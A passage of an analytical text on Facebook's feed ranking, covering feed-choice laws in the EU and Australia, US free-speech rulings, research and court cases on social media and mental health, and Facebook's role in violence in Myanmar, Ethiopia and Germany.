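On accounts that define coercion by a threat, a party that must attack its opponents or lose its audience is not coerced, though it might say that it had no choice. Nobody threatened it, and Facebook neither asked Polish politicians to be negative nor wanted them to be. The party's situation is closer to that of a farmer whose crop no longer sells, who may be desperate but has not been threatened.

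Facebook came much closer to coercion in Australia in February 2021. Parliament was debating a bill to make platforms pay publishers for news, and Facebook had warned that it would stop carrying news in the country if the bill passed. It then blocked news throughout Australia. It also blocked the pages of fire and health services, which it called a mistake. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook promised to restore the news.

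This was a threat compared with what normally happened, but less clearly one compared with what publishers were entitled to. If Facebook had no duty to carry news, it was only declining to trade on terms it disliked. But publishers had spent years building followings on the site with Facebook's encouragement, and people had come to rely on it for emergency warnings. The more a company invites others to depend on it, the weaker its claim that it may withdraw at any time for any reason. A company comes closest to coercing those who depend on it when it knows who can't do without it and attaches a condition to staying.

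### A legal right to another feed

Lawmakers have mostly responded by giving users more choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The rule has applied since August 2023. The alternative doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world instead of predicting what each user will like.

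Platforms could easily meet the requirement on paper by offering a feed without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled on a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom that Facebook and Instagram made this option hard to find and kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save users' choices. The case suggests that whether a choice lasts until the next time someone opens the app can matter more than whether an alternative exists.

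Australia took up that point in a law passed on 25 November 2026. The government's September announcement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), states that platforms must notify new and existing users and let those over 16 choose either personal recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow as their default feed. The plan does not require chronological defaults, although some coverage described it that way. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear. A company could still rank those posts by engagement unless the detailed rules forbid it. The minister has yet to make those rules, and the wider law has a 12-month transition period.

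Most experts would have preferred ranking to be off unless users asked for it, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, decided against this, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*. Asking users directly may still have a large effect. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, and Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But those people noticed almost no difference after refusing, while someone who gives up recommendations may find the feed dull within days and switch back.

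Government minister Murray Watt acknowledged that companies could try to work around the rules, after similar measures overseas drew criticism for hidden controls and repeatedly reset preferences (The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese social media laws spark clash*). In the same debate, the opposition's Michaelia Cash argued that the law gives the government too much control over what people see. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*).

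This objection is serious for anyone worried about domination, because a minister with wide discretion can also hold arbitrary power. A rule that offers every user the same two feeds gives her little opportunity to favour one opinion over another. The rest of the law gives her government more opportunity, because it obliges platforms to reduce foreseeable harms and sets fines of up to 5% of global revenue, as Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*. Aytac has proposed putting platforms' algorithms under boards of randomly selected citizens, so that neither companies nor governments control them. No large platform has tried this, and a board would need to understand systems that even the companies' engineers can find hard to predict.

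### Controls that the company provides

Meta lets Facebook users adjust their recommendations with a tool called "Your Algorithm." They can add or remove topics from the list of interests the system has inferred, or describe what they want to a chatbot. The tool covers the main feed and Reels, and Hutchinson reports that the system responds immediately. Facebook may also ask people who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" to explain what they liked or disliked about it.

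Besides sparing people unwanted posts, such a tool could help them reflect on who they are. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that people partly learn who they are from what others recommend to them, as when a mother asks her brash son whether he would really enjoy giving patients bad news. A feed can prompt the same kind of reflection, but only if users can tell why it recommended something. If Ana finds politics at the top of her list of interests, she might conclude that she is a political person, when the list only reflects what she watches at 11 at night. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control recommender systems and see why they recommend what they do.

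"Your Algorithm" gives Ana some control and a partial explanation. She can ask for less politics or fewer quarrels, but Facebook decides how far to follow her requests and doesn't publish the weights that rank the remaining posts. Facebook can also change or withdraw the tool at any time. In Pettit's terms, Ana's control is a permission from a generous master, whereas the European and Australian rules create a right.

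Proponents of the structural argument doubt all these remedies more fundamentally. They think companies answer every criticism with another individual setting because it keeps people from acting together. If Ana switches to a feed of accounts she follows, she still reads newspapers and politicians who write for everyone else's ranked feeds. Earlier ranking may also have shaped which accounts she follows, as it did for users of X. Her choice also does little to limit what the company can infer about people like her, because a model trained on a fraction of users can make predictions about the rest.

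This goes too far if it means that individual choices can never change the system. A newspaper's editors would have much less reason to write for the ranking if half of its followers chose a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, but little would change if only 2% did. So the effect of such a right on publishers and parties depends largely on how many people use it, and therefore on how the default is designed.

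Another approach lets people refuse a company's ranking without leaving their friends behind. On the social network Bluesky, outsiders can build feeds that any user can adopt. One of them, MySky, lets people adjust where its posts come from and ranks them partly by whether they seem constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. That is a small number beside Facebook's billions, and MySky's users sought it out. But the design avoids the trap that Bursztyn's students were in, because people can try a different ranking without first persuading a whole class to move.

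### Ranking as protected speech

In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits how legislatures can regulate feeds. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from discriminating against certain speakers or viewpoints, including by ranking their posts lower. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to, but the majority also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds.

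Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform produces expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing letters to print. She named Facebook's News Feed as an example. A state can't override those choices just to get a balance of opinion it considers better. On this view, the Texas law treated constitutionally protected editing as censorship.

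The majority left open the case of "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the answer might differ for an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like, because such an algorithm may not convey any message from the company. Much of Facebook's feed depends on predicted behaviour, but the company also demotes posts it considers objectionable, and in 2018 it deliberately favoured friends over strangers. The more of its own judgement Facebook puts into the ranking, the stronger its constitutional protection seems to be.

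This is in tension with Clegg's dinner analogy. The company stresses users' role in shaping the feed when it answers critics of its power, but stressing its own role helps it resist regulation. These claims can both be partly true of the same feed, but the more users' choices shape it, the stronger the first argument becomes and the weaker the second.

A company that claims its ranking as its own speech can also lose legal protection. American law generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. In August 2024, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold in *Anderson v. TikTok* that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendations, because they were the company's own expression. The ruling allowed a mother to pursue her case against TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to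 her.

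## Harm to well-being

The mother who sued TikTok could point to a particular video, but most complaints about social media and mental health are harder to trace to a specific cause. If a 15-year-old sleeps badly and dislikes her body after a year on Instagram, at least four things about the app could be responsible, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
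|---|---|
| Being on the platform at all | Similar people with and without the platform |
| What other users post | The same feed with those posts taken out |
| A feature such as notifications | The same app with the feature switched off |
| The ranking | The same pool of posts chosen or ordered by another rule |

She might also have become unhappy for reasons unrelated to Instagram and then spent more time there because she was unhappy. Each comparison therefore needs random assignment or something close to it.

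The causes of harm overlap, since the ranking determines which classmates' photos a student sees and a notification can bring her back to the feed at midnight. But they need different remedies. A chronological feed full of classmates' photos won't help if she is hurt by comparing herself with them. If notifications keep her awake, the company can switch them off without changing the ranking.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

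Some of the best evidence on Facebook itself comes from before it had a feed. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages until it opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which 775 colleges got access with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in depression rates instead of the rates themselves. Suppose 25% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 28% a year later, while at a college that doesn't have Facebook yet the share rises from 24% to 25%. The rate rose by 3 percentage points at the first college and 1 at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between the colleges, and of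 anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The method assumes that without Facebook the rates at both colleges would have changed by the same amount.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues put this at around 22% of the effect of losing a job. It is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effect grew the longer students had access, and was strongest among those whose sex, age and other fixed traits put them at greater risk of mental illness.

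The researchers think Facebook harmed students' well-being mainly by making it easier for them to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who therefore had more reason to feel left out. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. The researchers found no significant evidence that the harm came from Facebook taking up students' time and disrupting their lives.

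Ranking can't explain these results, because the News Feed appeared only as the roll-out ended. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the site in the study had profiles and friends but no feed of content. Seeing other people's profiles was apparently enough to make students feel worse. A ranked feed might have added to the problem by showing them the most enviable photos, or reduced it by mixing in news and jokes, but the study can't show which.

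Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook's introduction could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. They say the calculation depends on relatively strong assumptions. It is uncertain partly because it extends an estimate from the mid-2000s to years in which the site changed almost completely.

### Paying people to leave

Experiments can measure how current platforms affect well-being by paying people to stop using them. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

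Braghieri and colleagues note that the main sample consisted of people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would give it up for a month for $102. This left out anyone who valued Facebook more highly, so the result may not hold for its keenest users. Participants also knew they had deactivated their accounts and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The payment itself could also have cheered them up.

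*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election as part of the academics' project with Meta. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for only the first of those weeks. Everyone had agreed to a break and started one, so the comparison removes some of the effect of merely taking part. The table shows the results beside the earlier ones, but they are only roughly comparable because the studies used different indexes.

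| Study | What changed | Effect on well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges, 2004–2006 | Facebook arrived | −0.085 |
| Deactivation, 2018 | Four weeks without Facebook | +0.09 |
| Deactivation, 2020 | Six weeks without Facebook instead of one | +0.060 |
| Deactivation, 2020 | Six weeks without Instagram instead of one | +0.041 |

More than 35,000 people took part in the 2020 study, according to Northeastern University. The university compares the benefit with that of an average psychological intervention. It was 22% as large for Facebook and 15% as large for Instagram. (The university's article gives the two figures in the opposite order, but Facebook had the larger effect.) The improvement is modest, but it costs much less than therapy.

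The Facebook effect seems to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram pattern fits the common worry about young women and Instagram, but the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the pattern may be due to chance.

These experiments may understate the platforms' effects on a community because, as with Bursztyn's students, quitting alone has drawbacks that quitting together would not. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached a whole campus at once, so its estimate includes students' effects on one another, even on those who never joined.

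### Changing the ranking and keeping the app

Deactivation removes friends' photos, strangers' videos, notifications, advertisements and ranking all at once, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from any one of them. Experiments that changed only the feed produced less clear results. The five alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on well-being, while moving hostile posts down X's feed reduced the anger and sadness people reported as they scrolled.

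The null result is only weak evidence that ranking is harmless. Giving up Facebook for five extra weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge affected roughly a tenth of the time people spent on social media. If ranking caused half of Facebook's harm, even a harmless ranking would therefore have improved well-being by only about 0.003 standard deviations (0.060 × 0.5 × 0.1). An experiment with 9,386 people is too small to detect that effect. The alternative rankings were also designed mainly to reduce political hostility.

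Ranking could also do harm by keeping people on the app longer, whatever the posts contain. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of use, which suggests that this is possible. On the Chinese video platform where sleep reminders backfired, late-night use rose for weeks, but the experiment did not measure how people slept or felt.

A platform could separate the effects of feed ranking from those of notifications by dividing new users into four groups. Two would get a ranked feed and two a chronological one, and in each pair one group would get notifications and the other none. The comparison would also show whether notifications do more harm when they lead back to a ranked feed. Meta could run such a test through its ordinary A/B tests if it added questions about mood and sleep.

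### Evidence on adolescents

Public concern is mostly about adolescents, but the deactivation experiments studied adults. For younger people, researchers rely more on surveys and on studies that follow the same teenagers over time, and they disagree about what these show. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) summarises testimony from experts on both sides of the state's case against Meta over harm to children.

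The psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the state that depression has risen as teenagers have spent more time on social media. She said most studies that follow the same adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and she cited experiments in which people who cut down on it became less lonely and less depressed. In New Mexico, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less often, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide.

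The size of the decline in teenagers' mental health depends on the measure. The share of New Mexico's high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose 16% from 2013 to 2023. In another survey, major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled over almost the same period.

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have them without social media. The estimate is 20% for anxiety, and 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils. Ward also estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern only because of social media, and that this group makes up 21% of those with any such concern. That would mean nearly half of the age group has at least one concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21), so the definition must be broad.

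Epidemiologists call such a percentage an attributable fraction. The standard formula is:

attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of people exposed, and *R* is how many times as likely they are to have the symptom as unexposed people. If half of all teenagers are heavy users and heavy users are 1.5 times as likely to be depressed, the fraction is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. But this assumes that social media causes all of the extra risk. If half of the extra risk is there because depressed teenagers use social media more, *R* falls to 1.25 and the fraction to 11%.

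Ward adjusted for other influences that the state's survey recorded, and drew on medical studies with strong designs. But the survey can't rule out influences it didn't record, and asking teenagers once about their mood and phone use doesn't show which came first. The percentages are much less certain than they appear.

Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Another Meta expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. He considered the other experts' approach too restrictive because it left out much relevant evidence, such as what doctors and teachers had seen. Judges and scientists may reasonably reach different conclusions, because a judge, unlike a scientist, cannot wait for more evidence before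 deciding.

Other explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health include poverty, isolation, gun violence and parents' attitudes. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, also reports a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. They could still seriously harm some. An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 reported signs of problematic use among 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week, and late-night use that was probably displacing sleep among 7.4%. Other teenagers benefit, such as those who know nobody like themselves nearby but find them online. The average effect across all these groups could be close to zero.

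Little of the evidence on well-being concerns ranking. An internal presentation from 2023 stated that engagement terms have an especially strong influence on how teenagers' feeds are ranked. If so, the gap between what people click on and what they want may be widest for the users with the least self-control. Nobody has published an experiment that changed the ranking for teenagers and measured their mental health.

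### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia is testing a more drastic change, with platforms risking fines of up to A$54.6 million since 10 December 2025 if they fail to keep under-16s from having accounts. Nowak reports that only one in four teenagers surveyed before the ban planned to stop using social media, and that some shared tips for fooling the age checks, such as making a double chin. Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford Social Media Lab, pointed out that some teenagers would lose touch with teammates or grandparents.

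Hancock's lab is helping the government evaluate the ban, and that work was still under way at the end of August 2026. So the early evidence is about what teenagers intended to do, and doesn't yet show whether those who stopped became happier.

Unlike deactivation experiments, Australia's social media ban for under-16s also applies to a teenager's friends, so those who leave should miss less. But it started everywhere in the country on the same day, which leaves no Australian under-16s as a control group. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, although many of them are friends and affect one another.

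Evasion will also make any effect harder to detect. If only a quarter of teenagers stop using the apps, and stopping improves their well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, the average for the whole age group rises by 0.015 standard deviations. Such a small rise could mean that the apps are harmless or that most teenagers kept using them. Even a clear improvement would show only that the platforms do harm, not how much of the harm comes from ranking.

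### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, a woman known as Kaley G.M. sued several companies, saying that the design of YouTube and Instagram had made her addicted to them at a young age. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. It held Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

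Google and Meta invoked Section 230, the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this defense in June and refused a new trial. The court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider the content of posts (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*).

That instruction is meant to separate the design from the posts, which works for a notification that wakes someone at night. It works less well for ranking and endless scrolling, which affect people only through the posts they deliver. For example, endless scrolling would not addict anyone if all the posts were dull.

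Meta appealed the verdict in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). The verdict concerns one person, so even if it stands, it can't show how common such harm is.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first trial, jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. The court asked them how many New Mexicans under 18 had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. In March 2026 the jury settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The penalty was for Meta's statements and omissions, and didn't require proof that using the platforms had made anyone ill.

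Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. On 6 August 2026 he ruled that it had, and that Facebook and Instagram were a "substantial contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. Under New Mexico law, a cause of a harm need not be its only cause, so the judge could accept that hardship at home and other companies' apps had contributed too.

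Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years, and reduced the amount because other social media companies share the responsibility.

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not close it or interfere with what it makes. The judge agreed, and counted children's psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. The order addresses each feature separately.

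| Feature | Order for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, except messages from people they are connected to and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent or guardian agrees |
| Total use | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together |
| Autoplay and endless scrolling | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

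The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. The most active 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site, or about 145 hours a month.

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations contribute to addictive or problematic use, and wrote that recommendations can draw users into harmful "rabbit holes". The order does not restrict these features, partly because they determine how people see other users' posts, so restricting them could violate the First Amendment or Section 230. Another reason is that Meta's rivals, which were not part of the case, also use them. The features in the table are therefore the ones a court felt able to restrict, and not necessarily the most harmful.

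The judge also called the state's requests on the algorithm "vague and aspirational". Narayanan, who testified as an expert, had said that Meta could optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. These are reasonable aims for a company, but a court would have to decide when a feed had become educational enough. A more precise order, such as giving predicted comments zero weight for users under 18, would be easy to check but would still face the constitutional objection.

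The order does restrict one kind of recommendation, suggestions of people to connect with. Meta may no longer recommend a New Mexico minor's account to an adult who has no connection with it. In a 2019 internal test, teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. A Meta employee wrote in 2020 that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

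Harm is much easier to attribute to Meta's software when it introduces an adult to a child than when a teenager becomes depressed. Meta's records can show that the software suggested the connection, and without the suggestion the two would probably never have met. Depression has many possible causes, and no record shows which post or feature triggered it in a particular teenager.

If the limits take effect, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep in New Mexico with changes in Arizona, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. Such a study would measure the combined effect of several limits, but not the effect of ranking, which stays the same in both states. The order may also make independent research easier, because it requires Meta to keep its research data programmes open and lets university review boards decide who may use them.

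Meta told ABC News it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). The five-year period for the limits pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. In federal court, 29 states have jointly sued Meta over features they say addict children, and the first four states were due to go to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026.

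## Hatred and violence

The most serious charge against Facebook is that it helped cause mass violence, above all in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west. Soldiers killed thousands of people, raped women and girls and burned down hundreds of villages, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, monks, officers and ordinary users had called the Rohingya dogs, invaders and terrorists on Facebook.

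Facebook may have contributed to hatred and violence in Myanmar in three ways. It employed very few people who could read Burmese and take down hateful posts. Its ranking may have shown those posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them. It had also become almost the whole internet for people in Myanmar, so propaganda on Facebook had little competition. A chronological feed would have removed the effect of ranking but not the other two problems.

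### What three investigations concluded

A fact-finding mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2018 that Myanmar's senior generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective", but said that independent examination was still needed to establish how far posts had led to real violence. TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence* reports a stronger remark the investigators made in March 2018, but the final report's passage on Facebook does not use the word "determining".

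Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people. The resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) found that people were using Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". BSR judged that Facebook did not cause or contribute to the danger, and was only "linked" to it through its users' actions.

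These terms come from the UN's principles on business and human rights. A company that contributes to a harm should help to repair it. One that is merely linked to a harm should use its influence to reduce it, but doesn't have to compensate the victims. News outlets reported the BSR assessment as an admission of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that the assessment's findings differ from those reports.

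Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues mainly that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. It concludes that Facebook "substantially contributed" to the abuses against them and owes them a remedy. Amnesty interviewed refugees and activists and drew on documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

The disagreement between BSR and Amnesty therefore depends largely on what Facebook's ranking did. "Linked" is at least a defensible description if Facebook merely carried other people's posts, but if its software picked out hateful posts and showed them to people, the company itself acted. A Facebook employee made this point in a leaked memo of March 2020, writing that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed" because every post gets a score.

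Neither of the 2018 investigations could settle the matter. Chris Sidoti, one of the UN mission's three members, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. BSR focused on how Facebook enforced its rules and recommended that the company study how hate speech spread in Myanmar.

### Too few people who could read Burmese

There is strong evidence that Facebook moderated content poorly in Myanmar. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, who worked in Dublin. According to an investigation that Amnesty International cites, it still had only five in April 2018, for 18 million users. In June 2018 Facebook told US legislators that it had added dozens over the previous two years, but it has never said how many it employed during the killings.

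A Facebook post called a man a "national traitor" for supposedly helping the UN investigators, and commenters called for his death. The investigators reported the post four times, and Facebook replied each time that it broke no rule. Facebook took it down several weeks later, after the investigators went through a contact at the company. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still circulating.

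In June 2017, Facebook staff told Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology organisation in Yangon, that they reviewed reported posts within six hours on average. Rio's team tested this and found that most reports took more than 48 hours to get a response, if they got one at all. A post can reach most of its audience in that time.

Facebook admitted this failure in November 2018, when its policy manager Alex Warofka wrote that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence (Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*). By then the company had more than 60 staff working on Myanmar and had banned 20 military individuals and organisations. It acted on about 64,000 pieces of content there in the third quarter of 2018, according to Facebook (2018). The admission concerns moderation, not whether the ranking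 had helped the posts spread.

### When Facebook is the internet

In 2009 fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet access at home. By January 2018 about 20 million people were online, and the country had as many Facebook users as internet users, BSR reports. Most new phones came with Facebook already installed, and shopkeepers often set up the customer's account.

In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), Schissler describes Facebook's position in those years as a de facto monopoly. Schissler also argues that most accounts of the violence focus too narrowly on posts insulting the Rohingya. Other posts might also help cause violence, for instance by glorifying the army without mentioning its victims.

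The army exploited this monopoly. A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), studied 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 and found that they belonged to a secret military network (*Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, The Jakarta Post, 2024). The pages carried more than 10,000 hateful posts, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military’s spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*.

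Propaganda can do great harm through a dominant medium without ranking, such as radio, where everyone who tunes in to a station hears the same programme. Amnesty cites a study of the Rwandan genocide that found 65–77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred than in villages that couldn't.

Some of the most popular posts in Myanmar would have reached a large audience in any feed. In October 2016, a well-known meteorologist with over 1.5 million followers called on people to unite against a "common enemy" and guard the country's western border. The post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, according to the mission's detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council. Ranking may have raised these counts, but they don't show by how much.

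Other messages spread outside the feed, so ranking did not affect them. In September 2017 people passed on warnings through Facebook's Messenger app. Buddhists received warnings that Muslims were about to attack, and Muslims received warnings that Buddhists were. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. This is some of the clearest evidence connecting Facebook's products to particular acts of violence.

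### Evidence about the ranking itself

Amnesty's case against the algorithms rests on a smaller body of evidence, most of it from other places or later years.

| Evidence | Place and date | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook counted anti-hate stickers as engagement, which spread the posts they were meant to criticise | Myanmar, 2014 | Activists' account, without figures |
| Recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups | Internal research, 2016 | Concerns groups, not the feed, and not Myanmar |
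| Hate and misinformation measures improved when Facebook removed its predictions of onward sharing | Internal experiments, described in December 2019 | Not specific to Myanmar |
| Over 70% of views of a video by the monk Wirathu came from automatic suggestions | Myanmar, 2020 | Three years after the killings, and in a video player |

Deadly riots broke out in Mandalay in July 2014 after a false post accused two Muslim men of rape. With Facebook's help, activists then designed stickers with peaceful messages that users could place on hateful posts. The activists came to believe that the ranking software mistakenly counted each sticker as another sign that people enjoyed the post.

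The internal experiments are the best evidence in the table, because Facebook changed the ranking and measured the effect. They support the general claim that ranking posts by how likely people are to share them exposes more people to hatred. They don't show how large the effect was in Myanmar in 2017, when the ranking was different. Facebook introduced its weights for "meaningful social interactions" only in 2018, after the worst of the killing.

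The video is the most direct evidence that Facebook's software promoted hatred in Myanmar. Wirathu was a leading figure in the campaign against Muslims. Facebook had supposedly banned him in 2018, yet the system that queues the next video was suggesting his to people who had not asked for it. Amnesty also quotes an aid worker who remembers that in 2017 the vilest posts, with the most angry reactions, got the most prominence. That fits what Facebook's researchers later found, but one person's memory can't show how much of that prominence came from ranking and how much from the number of hateful posts.

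Ranking may have influenced what people wrote as well as what they saw. Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which paid publishers according to how many people viewed and clicked on their articles, came to Myanmar in 2016. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate news outlets. That number fell to two in 2017 and zero in 2018. Sites that published whatever got clicks replaced the news outlets, and many ran stories claiming that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques.

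Even perfect data on who saw a post would not show whether reading it led anyone to kill. The UN mission describes Facebook posts from 2016 that called for the removal of U Ko Ni, a Muslim lawyer who advised the governing party. A gunman killed him at Yangon airport in January 2017, but this does not prove that the posts influenced the killer. The army also planned its operations, and it had persecuted the Rohingya long before it had Facebook pages. Rio concludes that nobody can easily tie the events of 2017 to individual posts, but that years of propaganda helped the army by making the public support it.

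Facebook could estimate how much its ranking increased the audience for hateful posts in Myanmar. It has said it kept the data from the military accounts and pages it removed. For each hateful post, it could count the views that came from followers, reshares and recommendations, then estimate how many people would have seen the post in a chronological feed. Amnesty asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms amplifying hatred. Meta replied that its later investments in Myanmar had been significant and that it could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits. Rohingya refugees had sued it for $150 billion in late 2021.

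### Ethiopia and the case in Kenya

Facebook faced similar accusations over the war that began in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. Facebook posts in autumn 2021 named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of supporting the rebels. Gunmen shot him dead outside his home on 3 November. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts before the killing and that Facebook acted on one of them only afterwards.

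In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, the human rights researcher Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan legal group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Nairobi, where moderators for the region had worked. They want more moderators for African languages, changes to stop the algorithm from promoting incitement, and a compensation fund of more than a billion dollars. Meta has said it employs staff with local knowledge and invests heavily in removing incitement. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, leaving the claims about moderation and ranking for trial.

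The explanation that Facebook was the whole internet is weaker in Ethiopia, where only a small minority of people used it. The son's complaint about his reports concerns moderation, but his complaint about the algorithm requires evidence of how many people saw the posts because Facebook had ranked them highly. A court could order Meta to produce records of this for a handful of posts, which would be far easier than reconstructing years of propaganda in Myanmar. The court would still have to decide whether the killers had seen the posts.

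### Anti-refugee attacks in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the economists Müller and Schwarz (2021) looked for a causal link between Facebook and violence in Germany, which has good records. They studied 3,335 attacks on refugees over two years. For each week, they measured how much people posted about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). They then tested whether attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in similar towns with few.

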